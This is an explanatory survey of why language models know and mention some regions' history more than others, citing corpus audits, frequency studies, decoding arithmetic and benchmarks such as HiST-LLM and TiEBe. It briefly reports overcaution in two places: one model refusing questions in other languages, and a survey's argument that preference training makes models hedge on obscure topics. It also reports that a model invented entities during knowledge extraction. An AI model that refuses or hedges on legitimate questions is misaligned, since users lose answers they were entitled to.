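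### Which pages reach the corpus

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Developers then discard most of the pages it did fetch. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that filtering for one open model cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, or 15.1%, by removing pages from banned addresses, very short or repetitive pages, and text in languages other than English.

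The archive is already uneven by language. About 40% of its documents are classified as English, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) reports that Portuguese is the world's fifth most spoken language but accounts for only about 2% of pages. It also reports that one common set of cleaning rules removed about 20% of the Portuguese documents and another removed about 43%.

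Region is harder to measure than language because few pages state where they come from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to infer region from the web addresses of 30.9 billion documents in two large open corpora, but could assign one to only 25.6%. Even their most confident labels matched the server's location in just 22% of sampled cases and the page's declared locale in 41%. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since a site for Egyptian readers may run on a French server. A region label also describes the website rather than its subject, so a history of Benin on a British museum's site would count as British.

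*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, an audit by Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), recorded where the organisations that released each dataset have their headquarters. Organisations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the text, and those in North America and Europe for 93%. The concentration among countries has not changed significantly since 2013. Almeida and colleagues credit the audit when they write that data from South America makes up less than 0.2% of training datasets on average, but the audit's figure describes the location of the organisations, not the origin of the text. If a Californian laboratory released a million pages of Brazilian writing, all of it would count as North American. The text part of the audit also covers 3,717 datasets for post-training, not pretraining corpora. It is therefore good evidence of who assembles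 the examples that shape assistants, but little evidence of how much South American text models are trained on.

Counting state-media articles shows more directly whose official accounts reach a corpus, although these articles cover news rather than history. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million of them in the same two corpora. The United States had the most English pages (15.7 million), followed by Russia (8.3 million), Australia (6.7 million) and the United Kingdom (6.4 million). South Africa and Egypt were the only African countries in the top 16. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of these English pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. The final jump came mainly from independent publishers blocking crawlers, so publishers that opt out also change whose accounts remain in the corpus. State media never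 exceeded about 0.6% of all English pages, but they supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur text.

The researchers then supplied state-media articles to models through retrieval and asked about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country the articles came from, most strongly when the articles were in English.

Filters also add some skew. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to work out where their creators were, then ran ten common filters on pages from those sites. One filter that detects English removed pages from East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Language filters sometimes mistook the names of people and places for foreign text, though some of the pages did mix languages. A page full of Akan royal names might be misidentified in the same way, but the researchers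 did not sort pages by subject. Asian pages still had the lowest scores on every language filter after the researchers allowed for topic, but a country's GDP had no significant relationship with its pages' scores.

That filter removed only about 5% of all pages at the threshold the researchers chose, so it kept most East Asian pages. A set of rules about length and repetition removed 31% of East Asian pages and 26% of Northern European ones. The larger imbalance existed before these filters ran, because most of the websites came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

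Filtering also extends Wikipedia's influence beyond its own articles. Many developers use a small model to score pages for educational value and keep only those above a threshold. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from one widely used classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5. Across three classifiers, 5% to 7% of the pages passed a threshold only after being rewritten. Such filtering favours pages that sound like Wikipedia, but the study did not test whether it also favours the countries that Wikipedia covers best. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that C4, an older corpus made by filtering Common Crawl with simple rules, leans heavily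 towards Wikipedia, patents and American news.

Models from different developers seem to have similar regional strengths. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) measured how well two families of models, OPT and BLOOM, predicted English tweets from 927 places. Every sample contained the same 250 keywords, to keep the subject matter comparable. Both families did best on tweets from the United States and the United Kingdom and worst on tweets from South and Southeast Asia. Apart from the smallest BLOOM model, the two families' scores correlated in the upper 0.80s, even though OPT was trained on English alone and BLOOM on 46 languages. The test mostly concerns how people write, and the models are small and old, but it suggests that the skew comes from something web corpora share rather than from one developer's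 choices.

### How often a fact appears

A model is much more likely to recall a fact that appears often in its pretraining corpus. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model, on 1,197 general facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. They used versions of the model that its developers had saved during pretraining. The model's pretraining corpus is searchable, so they estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both the fact's subject and its answer.

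The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was weak after 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, when the model had trained on about 20 billion and 41 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It reached 0.95 by 30,000 steps, or 125 billion tokens, which was less than a tenth of the way through training, and was still 0.93 at 400,000 steps, or 1.7 trillion tokens.

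These correlations describe averages over many facts, and frequency predicts recall of any single fact less reliably. When the researchers predicted recall from a simple frequency cut-off, they were right for 60% of facts in Spanish and 84% in Greek. They were right for 82% in English, but the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time would have been nearly as accurate.

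Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, looked at Wikipedia specifically. They trained eight small models on the English edition alone and counted the sentences that mention both halves of each fact. On multiple-choice questions, the models chose correctly for 26% to 33% of facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and for 79% to 89% of those that appeared more often. To describe the whole range, the researchers fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x appearances:

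F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A higher α means that a model learns more from each appearance. The best of the eight had an α of 0.12, which gives these predictions:

| Appearances in Wikipedia | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 62% |

The curve is too low for very common facts, since this model scored 85% on those appearing more than 1,024 times, but it captures the diminishing returns. If typical facts about French history appear 100 times and typical facts about Nigerian history 10 times, the predicted accuracy gap is 15 percentage points for a tenfold difference in coverage. A test of accuracy can therefore make the sources look more balanced than they are. The larger models did better on rare facts but not consistently better on common ones, so the accuracy gap may be narrower in today's leading models, which are far larger than any of these.

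A model can sometimes recall a fact that is rare in one language because it is common in another. In Catalan, OLMo-7B recalled 384 of the 1,197 facts even though they fell below the frequency cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. This transfer happened mostly early in pretraining and was largely limited to relations that involve names. It could help a model answer in Yoruba about an event that English sources cover well, but it cannot help with the reign of a king who is obscure in every language, which is the usual difficulty with thinly documented histories.

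Recall also depends on the name in the question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for the same facts under different names. In a preliminary check on one model, 23.7% of the question pairs produced one right answer and one wrong. Changes of spelling reduced recall only a little, while alternative names and abbreviations reduced it more. Recall was also better when the corpus mentioned an entity more often across all its names, beyond the effect of how often the name in the question appeared. This matters for countries and cities that changed their names after independence. For example, a model might give a fact when asked about Upper Volta but not when asked about Burkina Faso.

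### Models that have read only Wikipedia

In an ordinary chatbot, Wikipedia's influence is mixed with that of the rest of the web. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training 12 models only on English Wikipedia. The models had between 170 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained for one, two, four or six passes through the text.

The researchers also traced mentions of people, places, events and other entities in the text. They combined Wikipedia's own hyperlinks with software that matches names to Wikidata entries and software that identifies whom or what phrases such as "she" or "the team" refer to. The resulting index covers 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities and shows exactly when each entity appeared in each model's training. Searching by entity is more reliable than searching for a string of letters, since "Benin"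 may be a kingdom, a city or a modern republic. In the researchers' tests, the index's precision stayed above 97%, while that of string searches fell as low as 27%.

The models show the same dependence on frequency. They correctly answered 7.4% of a standard set of general questions, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. They learned frequent facts more readily but forgot them more often during training. They retained a fact better when the text named the entity in full. None of these tests concerned history, and the researchers did not group the results by region.

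A test of inheritance could start from this index. An evaluator would use Wikidata to attach a country and a period to each entity, then count the mentions by country and decade. The evaluator would then prompt the models with openings such as "The history of Ghana began" and record which people, places and dates they produced. Comparing these outputs with the counts would show any amplification, and no other text would confound the comparison. The main weakness is that these models only continue text and have learned few facts, so they could not write a full national history. Establishing the cause would still require retraining the models with different amounts of text on each continent.

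### How a majority becomes the only answer

A model may have learned two accounts and still produce only one. It generates text one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking one with a decoding rule. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Lowering a sampling setting called temperature, T, below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more probable.

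Suppose that 60% of texts on Ghana's history open with the Portuguese in 1471 and 40% open with the Akan states. A model has learned these proportions exactly, and its first token settles which opening it will write. The probability of the Portuguese opening is then

P = 0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

| Decoding | Portuguese opening | Akan opening |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 60% | 40% |
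| Sampling, T = 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Sampling, T = 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature can amplify a skew even when the model has learned the proportions in its sources correctly. At a temperature of 1, the answers match the sources. At 0.5, the gap between the two openings nearly doubles, from 20 percentage points to 38. Under greedy decoding the gap is 100 points, so everyone who typed the same question would get an answer that starts with the Portuguese.

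Other settings remove rare options altogether. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. If three openings have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, a threshold of 90% eliminates the third. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, lists this as one way that knowledge stored in a model can fail to reach the reader.

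Real answers are more complicated because a model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to whole accounts of the past. If half of the Portuguese openings begin with "In" and half with "Portuguese", each of those tokens has a probability of 30%. Greedy decoding would then choose the minority Akan opening, at 40%. A long answer can also include both accounts, so the effect should be greatest when a question allows only one answer, such as the most important event in a country's history. An evaluator who asks such a question once, at a temperature of zero, will see only the answer that greedy decoding produces.

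### Tracing answers back to documents

A model's answers can be skewed even when decoding adds very little skew. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had OLMo-7B complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 completions on food and 300 on clothing. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.95, which kept the completions close to the model's own probabilities.

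The researchers then checked whether the model had learned each pairing of a culture with a food or garment from documents in its pretraining corpus. They counted a document as evidence if it mentioned both and dealt mainly with that culture, or if it mentioned them within two sentences of each other and was not dominated by other cultures. For each culture, they divided the number of these documents by the total number that mentioned the item. If one culture's share was far above the others (a z-score of at least 2.6), they classed the item as memorised for that culture.

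By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing. The true shares may be higher. An item that the model produced for six or seven cultures cannot pass, because the highest possible z-score in so small a group is below 2.5.

The remaining items fell into three types. Some were generic, such as chicken or jeans, which the model offered for at least half of the cultures. These tended to be extremely common words in the corpus. Others belonged to a different culture, such as kimonos offered as Korean clothing, and tended to come from cultures that the corpus mentions often. The rest were vague descriptions, such as "robe". Frequently mentioned cultures also had more memorised items, while some rarely mentioned cultures had none.

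In a history of a thinly documented country, a model might similarly fill the early centuries with generic statements about trade and farming, or borrow events from a better-known neighbour. This is a guess, because the study covered only food and clothing. Its method also finds associations between documents and answers, not causes. Tests of which nationalities come up when a model lists what it has learned are closer to history, but they also start from the model's outputs.

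### What post-training changes

Post-training could strengthen a regional skew, weaken it or leave it unchanged, and the evidence does not yet show which. Wikipedia can influence an assistant during post-training as well as pretraining. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied more than a trillion tokens in the post-training datasets that Longpre and colleagues audited. That is hundreds of times the length of English Wikipedia, presumably because many datasets reuse the same articles. Text generated by other models, mostly OpenAI's, had grown to about a tenth of the encyclopedia total by 2024. A new model could acquire an older model's regional skew from such text without being trained on the original sources.

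Badhe and colleagues argue that rewarding the answers people prefer encourages models to hedge on obscure subjects, or to fall back on a generic style that leaves out rare details. A model trained this way might write a vague paragraph about a country's history before 1800 even if it had learned more. The same caution might also keep it from inventing kings and battles. Their survey draws on studies of other tasks, so neither effect is established for history.

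*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ten assistants from 2024 on 100 questions with no good answer, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the United Kingdom. These questions require little knowledge of any region. GPT-3.5 chose a region 95 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. The score counts every choice, whichever region it favours, so a model that chose at random would get the maximum bias score. The researchers suggest that post-training may explain the lower scores, but say the study cannot establish the cause within its scope. The assistants also differed in size, design and pretraining data. A fairer comparison would put the same history questions to one model before and after post-training, with the same decoding settings, but none of these studies does this.

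## Do models know less about the history of some continents?

If a model's accuracy depends mostly on how often its training text repeats a fact, it should be lowest for the continents that web sources cover least. Tests partly confirm this. On expert questions about societies before the Industrial Revolution, models available in 2024 did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, but the differences between regions were small, and Europe ranked only sixth of eight. On questions about events since 2015, accuracy differs between countries by up to about 40 percentage points. In both cases, some of the gap comes from the choice of questions rather than the region.

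### Expert questions about 600 past societies

In *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues built a detailed regional test from the Seshat Global History Databank, which historians, archaeologists and research assistants have compiled since 2011. The compilers picked 35 areas around the world, such as the Paris Basin, Upper Egypt and the Niger Inland Delta, and recorded information about the societies that occupied each one over time. The version in the test has about 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, mostly from 4000 BCE to 1850 CE. It covers 383 characteristics, including writing, courts, weapons and religious practices, and cites more than 2,700 scholarly references.

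The researchers turned each data point into a question about whether a society had a given characteristic, with four possible answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. The inferred answers apply when the evidence is indirect, so the correct answer depends on how good the evidence is as well as what it shows. The prompt told the models to act as history experts, gave them four worked examples and asked them to explain their reasoning before choosing.

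"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model that always chose it would get nearly half of them right without knowing anything. To prevent this, Hauser and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which gives the four answers equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄) / 4

A₁ is the share of "present" questions that the model got right, and the other three terms are the equivalent shares for the other answers. A model that always chose "present" would score 25%, the same as one that guessed at random.

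In August 2024 the researchers tested seven models. Scores ranged from 33.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to 46.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. When the researchers scored answers only on presence or absence, where chance is 50%, the range was 57.6% to 63.2%. The models therefore made many errors about presence or absence itself, not just about whether the evidence was direct or indirect.

| Region | Questions | Average of seven models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
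|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 2,178 | 42.1% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Central and South Asia | 8,140 | 40.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| North America | 1,915 | 40.4% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 8,525 | 39.5% | 46.1% | 43.8% |
| East and South-East Asia | 8,432 | 39.4% | 44.7% | 44.1% |
| Europe | 4,828 | 38.9% | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,547 | 36.5% | 42.6% | 40.8% |
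| Oceania | 1,012 | 35.5% | 38.0% | 40.5% |

Hauser and colleagues describe the models' knowledge as relatively even across regions, and were somewhat surprised that Europe did not come first. The regional averages span only 6.6 points, but the differences look larger after adjusting for guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, the average is 18.5 for Europe, 15.3 for sub-Saharan Africa and 14.0 for Oceania. The score for sub-Saharan Africa is therefore about a sixth lower than Europe's, and the score for Oceania about a quarter lower.

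All seven models scored lower on Oceania than on Europe. Six also scored lower on sub-Saharan Africa than on Europe, although GPT-4 Turbo's difference of 1.8 points is small enough to be chance. The exception was GPT-3.5, which scored 37.3% on sub-Saharan Africa and 33.9% on Europe.

These regional averages depend heavily on a few places. "Sub-Saharan Africa" consists of two areas in West Africa, the Ghanaian coast and the Niger Inland Delta in what is now Mali, and the delta supplies 84% of the questions. The score is therefore almost no evidence of what models know about Ethiopia, Great Zimbabwe or Kongo. GPT-4 Turbo scored 25.2% on the Ghanaian coast, no better than guessing, while GPT-4o scored 39.2%. GPT-4o also scored 45.1% on Hawaii, above its European average, and 33.5% on Iceland, below its score for either West African area. Some of these places have only a few hundred questions,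 so their scores are rough. Still, a different choice of places could have changed the order of the regions.

Period made a bigger difference than region. The models averaged 45.1% for 8000 to 6000 BCE and 35.7% for the period after 1500 CE. Given Wikipedia's bias toward recent events, we would expect the opposite. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models handle the limited knowledge of early societies well but struggle with the complexity of later ones. If so, the difficulty of the questions mattered more than the amount of text about each period.

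The databank has information on the Basin of Mexico from as early as 5000 BCE, but little on Oceania, where people settled late. Latin America's lead and Oceania's low score may therefore partly reflect the age of the societies in the questions.

Errors in the databank could also account for part of the 2.4-point gap between Europe and sub-Saharan Africa if they were concentrated in the less studied regions. Experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 data points, and the researchers expect review to change fewer than 5% of the rest, which is too few to explain the low scores overall. The databank's sources are mostly in English, which the researchers say probably makes its coverage of other regions less complete. They did not give the test to historians, so nobody knows whether experts would show the same regional pattern.

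All seven models are now old. Hauser said in a news item from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where he works, that the team looked forward to testing newer ones such as OpenAI's o3. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for the benchmark, *HiST-LLM*, also lists seven models, and it gives the benchmark's saturation status (whether models have nearly mastered it) as "unknown". The entry's scores appear to be simple percentages of correct answers. By that measure, Llama-3.1-70B is marginally ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, at 53.2% against 53.0%, but GPT-4 Turbo leads by five points on balanced accuracy. The choice of score could also change the order of regions.

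### Recent events in 22 countries

The gaps are far wider for very recent history. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on notable events between 2015 and April 2025, taken from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and for the world as a whole. For each event, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote a question from an outside source that Wikipedia cited, usually a news article. The nine models answered in their own words, and DeepSeek-V3 marked the answers. It agreed with a human marker on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

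The models scored at least 20 points lower on questions about each of twelve countries than on questions about the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Dates partly explain this, because 78% of the Congolese questions concern 2023 to 2025, compared with 31% of the American ones. Most of the models' training data ended in 2023, so it could not have covered many of the later events. When Almeida and colleagues counted only events before 2023, scores for nine countries were still at least 20 points lower, and the largest gap was 40 points.

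The earlier questions give a fairer comparison, but some countries have very few of them. The next table shows the number of English-language questions for six countries. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a model that answers half of the earlier questions correctly.

| Country | All questions | Questions before 2023 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,228 | 2,222 | ±2 points |
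| Indonesia | 1,339 | 1,101 | ±3 points |
| Nigeria | 248 | 130 | ±9 points |
| Ethiopia | 170 | 95 | ±10 points |
| Papua New Guinea | 59 | 34 | ±17 points |
| DR Congo | 144 | 31 | ±18 points |

A 40-point gap is too large for these margins to explain, but its exact size is uncertain. The countries where a precise estimate matters most have the fewest questions, because the test relies on events listed by Wikipedia's editors and on sources still online. The researchers found a usable source for only 17,370 of about 21,000 events.

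The models were more accurate about countries with larger economies. For events before 2023, the rank correlation between average accuracy and gross domestic product was 0.73 when the questions were in English. The correlation with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, was 0.55, but with 22 countries the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Population had almost no relationship with accuracy (0.15).

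Almeida and colleagues report a correlation above 0.7 with human development in their summary, but that figure applies to questions in each country's own language. Accuracy on those questions depends on both knowledge of the country and skill in its language. The researchers translated the questions for 16 countries, and for ten of them average accuracy changed by less than three points. It dropped sharply in Amharic, used for Ethiopia, and Tok Pisin, used for Papua New Guinea. Qwen2-72B lost accuracy in other languages largely because it refused to answer more often, and a refusal counts as a failure even if the model has learned the fact.

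The test measures knowledge of recent news, so its results may not hold for earlier centuries. Results from WorldBench may not either. Almeida and colleagues describe this benchmark as showing regional differences in how well models recall economic and social statistics.

### Newer models, mostly American questions

Regional differences persist in more recent models, though the evidence comes mainly from sport, entertainment, film and politics. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 9,045 questions that people wrote from Wikipedia tables. Each answer is a list of three to ten items, such as the songs by one artist that were nominated for a particular award.

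The score, F1, penalises both missing items and wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the model lists. If the right answer has four items and a model lists two of them and nothing else, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 60.7% when it reasoned before answering, while no model exceeded 36.5% without reasoning first. Most errors were failures of memory, since giving nine of the models the relevant Wikipedia page raised their scores by 34 to 65 points.

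Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran grouped the questions by continent and found that models of every family and size generally did best on the Americas and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia. They think training corpora contain too little about Africa and Asia. This explanation fits the evidence on frequency, but they did not examine any corpus.

North America supplies 78% of the questions, leaving about 2,000 for the rest of the world. The ranking doesn't adjust for subject. The models did much better on travel questions than on lifestyle questions, so an unusual share of either would raise or lower a continent's score. Most questions specify a range of years between 2000 and 2024, with an emphasis on 2017 onwards. Every model did better on the 30% of questions about facts that never change, such as the first eight presidents of the US Senate. The models may therefore do better on history questions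 than on the full set, but the continental scores combine questions about fixed facts with the rest.

### Results that run the other way

At least one test found no advantage for Western countries. Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, gave eight open models the date and time in one city and asked for the time in another, sometimes several hours later, using 289 cities in 217 countries. The best model, Llama3-70B, got 56.1% of the simpler questions right and 33.4% of those that also required adding hours. It did best when the second city was in Africa, well on South America and the area around Russia, and worse on North America and Oceania. There was no clear pattern by continent, income or population.

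A likely explanation is that questions about African cities were easier. Holtermann and colleagues examined 200 of Llama3-70B's errors on the harder questions and attributed about a quarter of them to mistakes with daylight saving time. Russia, most African countries and most of South America do not change their clocks, while most of the United States and Canada do. The researchers do not make this connection, but it fits their map well. The model also gave the correct time zone for 90% of the cities when asked directly, so many of its errors came from not using what it had learned.

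Even in this test, accuracy was higher for more familiar places. The researchers measured how predictable each model found the sentence "I live in" followed by a city and its country, as a rough guide to how often the place appeared in training. Llama3-70B's accuracy fell from 53.9% for pairs of cities with fairly predictable names to 29.9% for pairs with the least predictable ones. An obscure town in Canada could therefore be harder for the model than an African capital. These results don't measure knowledge of history, but they show that an accuracy gap can reverse when one region's questions require an extra step.

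*HistoryBankQA* tested five models in ten languages on the dates and order of events extracted from Wikipedia. Across all tasks, the models scored highest on average in Hindi and Indonesian, another unexpected ranking. When asked for the date of a single event, GPT-4o was right 48.8% of the time in English, 52.5% in Hindi and 60.3% in Indonesian.

This does not mean that GPT-4o knows more about Indian history than British history, because the questions in each language came from that language's own edition of Wikipedia and are about different events. The average English question may be more obscure, since the English pool has more than four million questions about single dates, including one on the release of a manga volume, while the Hindi pool has about 87,000. The ranking also depends on the model. Mistral-7B, which is much smaller, got 26% of the single-date questions right in English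 and 10% in Hindi.

The researchers acknowledge that their events are mainly Western, and they report scores only by language. But their database labels each event with the countries involved. Regrouping the answers by country and century would measure regional accuracy directly, if someone first removed the albums, films and sports careers.

### Why the gaps differ so much

Regional averages differ by less than seven points in HiST-LLM, while gaps between countries reach 40 points in TiEBe. Countries naturally vary more than whole regions, but the format of the answers also plays a part. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its expected score is

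score = k + (1 − k) / 4

Guessing would then make a 40-point gap in knowledge appear as a 30-point gap, but could not reduce it to seven points.

The kind of knowledge the questions require probably matters more. HiST-LLM covers the same characteristics for societies everywhere, so a model can often reason from general knowledge. A model that has learned almost nothing about a particular West African kingdom may still infer that its soldiers had iron weapons, because most kingdoms of the period did. But it can't work out who won a Congolese provincial election this way. General knowledge could therefore narrow the regional gaps in HiST-LLM results even if the models had learned far less about some regions than others.

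The choice of questions can also widen or narrow the measured gap. Wikipedia's yearly summaries supplied thousands of American events but fewer than 150 Congolese ones. If editors list only the most important events for a thinly covered country, the questions about it will tend to be easier, and the true gap will be larger than the measured one. If the list depends on which events a few volunteers happened to add, the questions could be harder. HiST-LLM avoids this problem because its areas were chosen in advance, but its questions can cover only what historians have recorded, so balance is hard to judge where the scholarship is unbalanced.

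Comparisons between different benchmarks are even harder to interpret. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, reviewed five tests of historical ability and found that performance collapsed when the tests moved from Western to global knowledge, when they used questions that models could not have seen in training, and when they required models to write answers instead of choosing from a list. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is beyond current frontier models, but he submitted the review in November 2025, so its conclusions apply at most to models available by then.

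Hauser and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exams, but 46.0% on HiST-LLM. A drop like this may have little to do with geography. High-school courses emphasise the West, yet GPT-4 Turbo did no better on HiST-LLM's European questions alone, scoring 44.4%. The drop may instead reflect differences between the tests, since HiST-LLM's questions are more specialised and cover the quality of the evidence, and its scoring is stricter.

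## Whose history do models bring up when they are free to choose?

A model could answer 80% of questions about both French and Nigerian history correctly and still never mention Nigeria unless someone asked about it. An accuracy test cannot detect this, because each question names its subject and the researcher decides how many questions each country gets. In a free-recall test, the researcher instead asks the model for a list of great leaders, or for everything it has learned about a subject, and counts which people and places come up. These counts measure coverage skew because they show what the model emphasizes when it chooses what to mention.

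In these tests, Americans and Britons far outnumber Indians and Chinese, and a few famous names dominate in every language. But most of the tests compare nations or languages rather than continents, and they count famous people of every kind, including footballers and film stars.

### Extracting what a model has learned

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, extracted a model's knowledge by questioning it repeatedly. They wanted to avoid availability bias, the tendency of researchers to test only what they think of asking. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer whose ideas anticipated the hyperlink:

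1. Ask the model for all the facts it has learned about Bush, as three-part statements such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT".
2. Have the model pick out the named people, places and things in its answers.
3. Ask the same question about each new name.
4. Repeat until the search is ten steps from Bush.

The resulting database, GPTKB, has 101 million statements about 2.9 million entities. The most common nationality is American, with 119,000 entries, followed by British (35,000), French (18,000), German (14,000) and Japanese (11,000). Indian has 7,000 entries and Chinese has 3,000, so the model produced 17 Americans for every Indian and about 40 for every Chinese person.

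The nationality counts don't cover only real people. The three largest nationalities add up to more than the 166,000 nationality statements attached to entities classed as persons, so the counts must include entities outside that class, perhaps fictional characters. Web searches confirmed the existence of only 74% of sampled entities, and the model sometimes invented series of names, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". If it invented Americans more often than Indians, the counts exaggerate the gap between how many real Americans and how many real Indians it has learned about.

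A larger version, built from the stronger model GPT-4.1, shows much the same pattern. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, compared each nationality's share of this version with its share of the world's population. The last column of the table gives the first share divided by the second, so a value above 1 means a nationality appears more often than expected from its population.

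| Nationality | Share of nationalities in the database | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 31.5% | 4.3% | 7.3 |
| British | 12.4% | 0.8% | 15.5 |
| French | 3.9% | 0.8% | 4.9 |
| German | 3.6% | 1.0% | 3.6 |
| Indian | 3.6% | 18.2% | 0.2 |
| Canadian | 3.3% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| Australian | 2.5% | 0.3% | 8.3 |
| Japanese | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.6 |
| Italian | 2.3% | 0.7% | 3.3 |
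| Russian | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| Chinese | about 1% | 17.6% | 0.06 |

Relative to population, Britons are the most overrepresented, at about twice the American ratio. The four mainly English-speaking countries in the table account for half of all recorded nationalities. No African or Latin American nationality is in the top ten, although Nigeria, Ethiopia and Brazil are among the ten most populous countries. The database's 63,000 cities are also skewed, with 32% in the United States, compared with 3.2% in India and 2.7% in China.

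*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) introduced GPTKB 2.0, built mainly with GPT-5.1. Earlier versions often counted one entity several times under different names. In a comparison, the old method found 365 members of the eurozone and the new one found 30 (the true number is 21). The new method also separates different entities that share a name. It reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities, and human checkers could verify 96% of a sample.

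The United States still led after these improvements. Hu and colleagues report 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China. The ratio is twice that of the first version, but the skew may not have doubled, because the Chinese figures are small and heavily rounded, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of entity.

The first version of GPTKB recorded nearly twice as many female as male entries, and GPTKB 2.0 recorded twice as many male as female. The American lead persisted through the changes of model and method that reversed this balance, so it is unlikely to be specific to one version.

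### Is the skew larger than in the sources?

Hu and colleagues judge the national bias in their first database to be stronger than Wikidata's. If Wikidata reflected what the model had read, this would be evidence that the model amplified the bias in its sources. But they give no Wikidata figures for comparison and instead cite *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter, 2021). That study compared Wikidata with real-world populations, both for people in general and for scientists, engineers and software developers. It found that Europeans and North Americans were overrepresented, but it did not examine any model.

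A newer audit, *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026), allows a rough comparison. It analysed more than 6 million people and found that Western Europe and North America made up about 53% of the citizenships listed. In the GPT-4.1 database, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Italy make up 57% of nationalities. Adding Spain, the Netherlands and the rest of the region would raise that figure, so the model's output seems more Western than Wikidata. Part of the difference could come from how each database records people, because only 38% of the people in Wikidata have a citizenship listed and stating nationality was optional for GPT-4.1.

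Wikidata is also only a stand-in for the training corpus, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Hu and colleagues suggest that English dominates that corpus. Running the same extraction on a model with a public corpus would allow a direct comparison with its training data.

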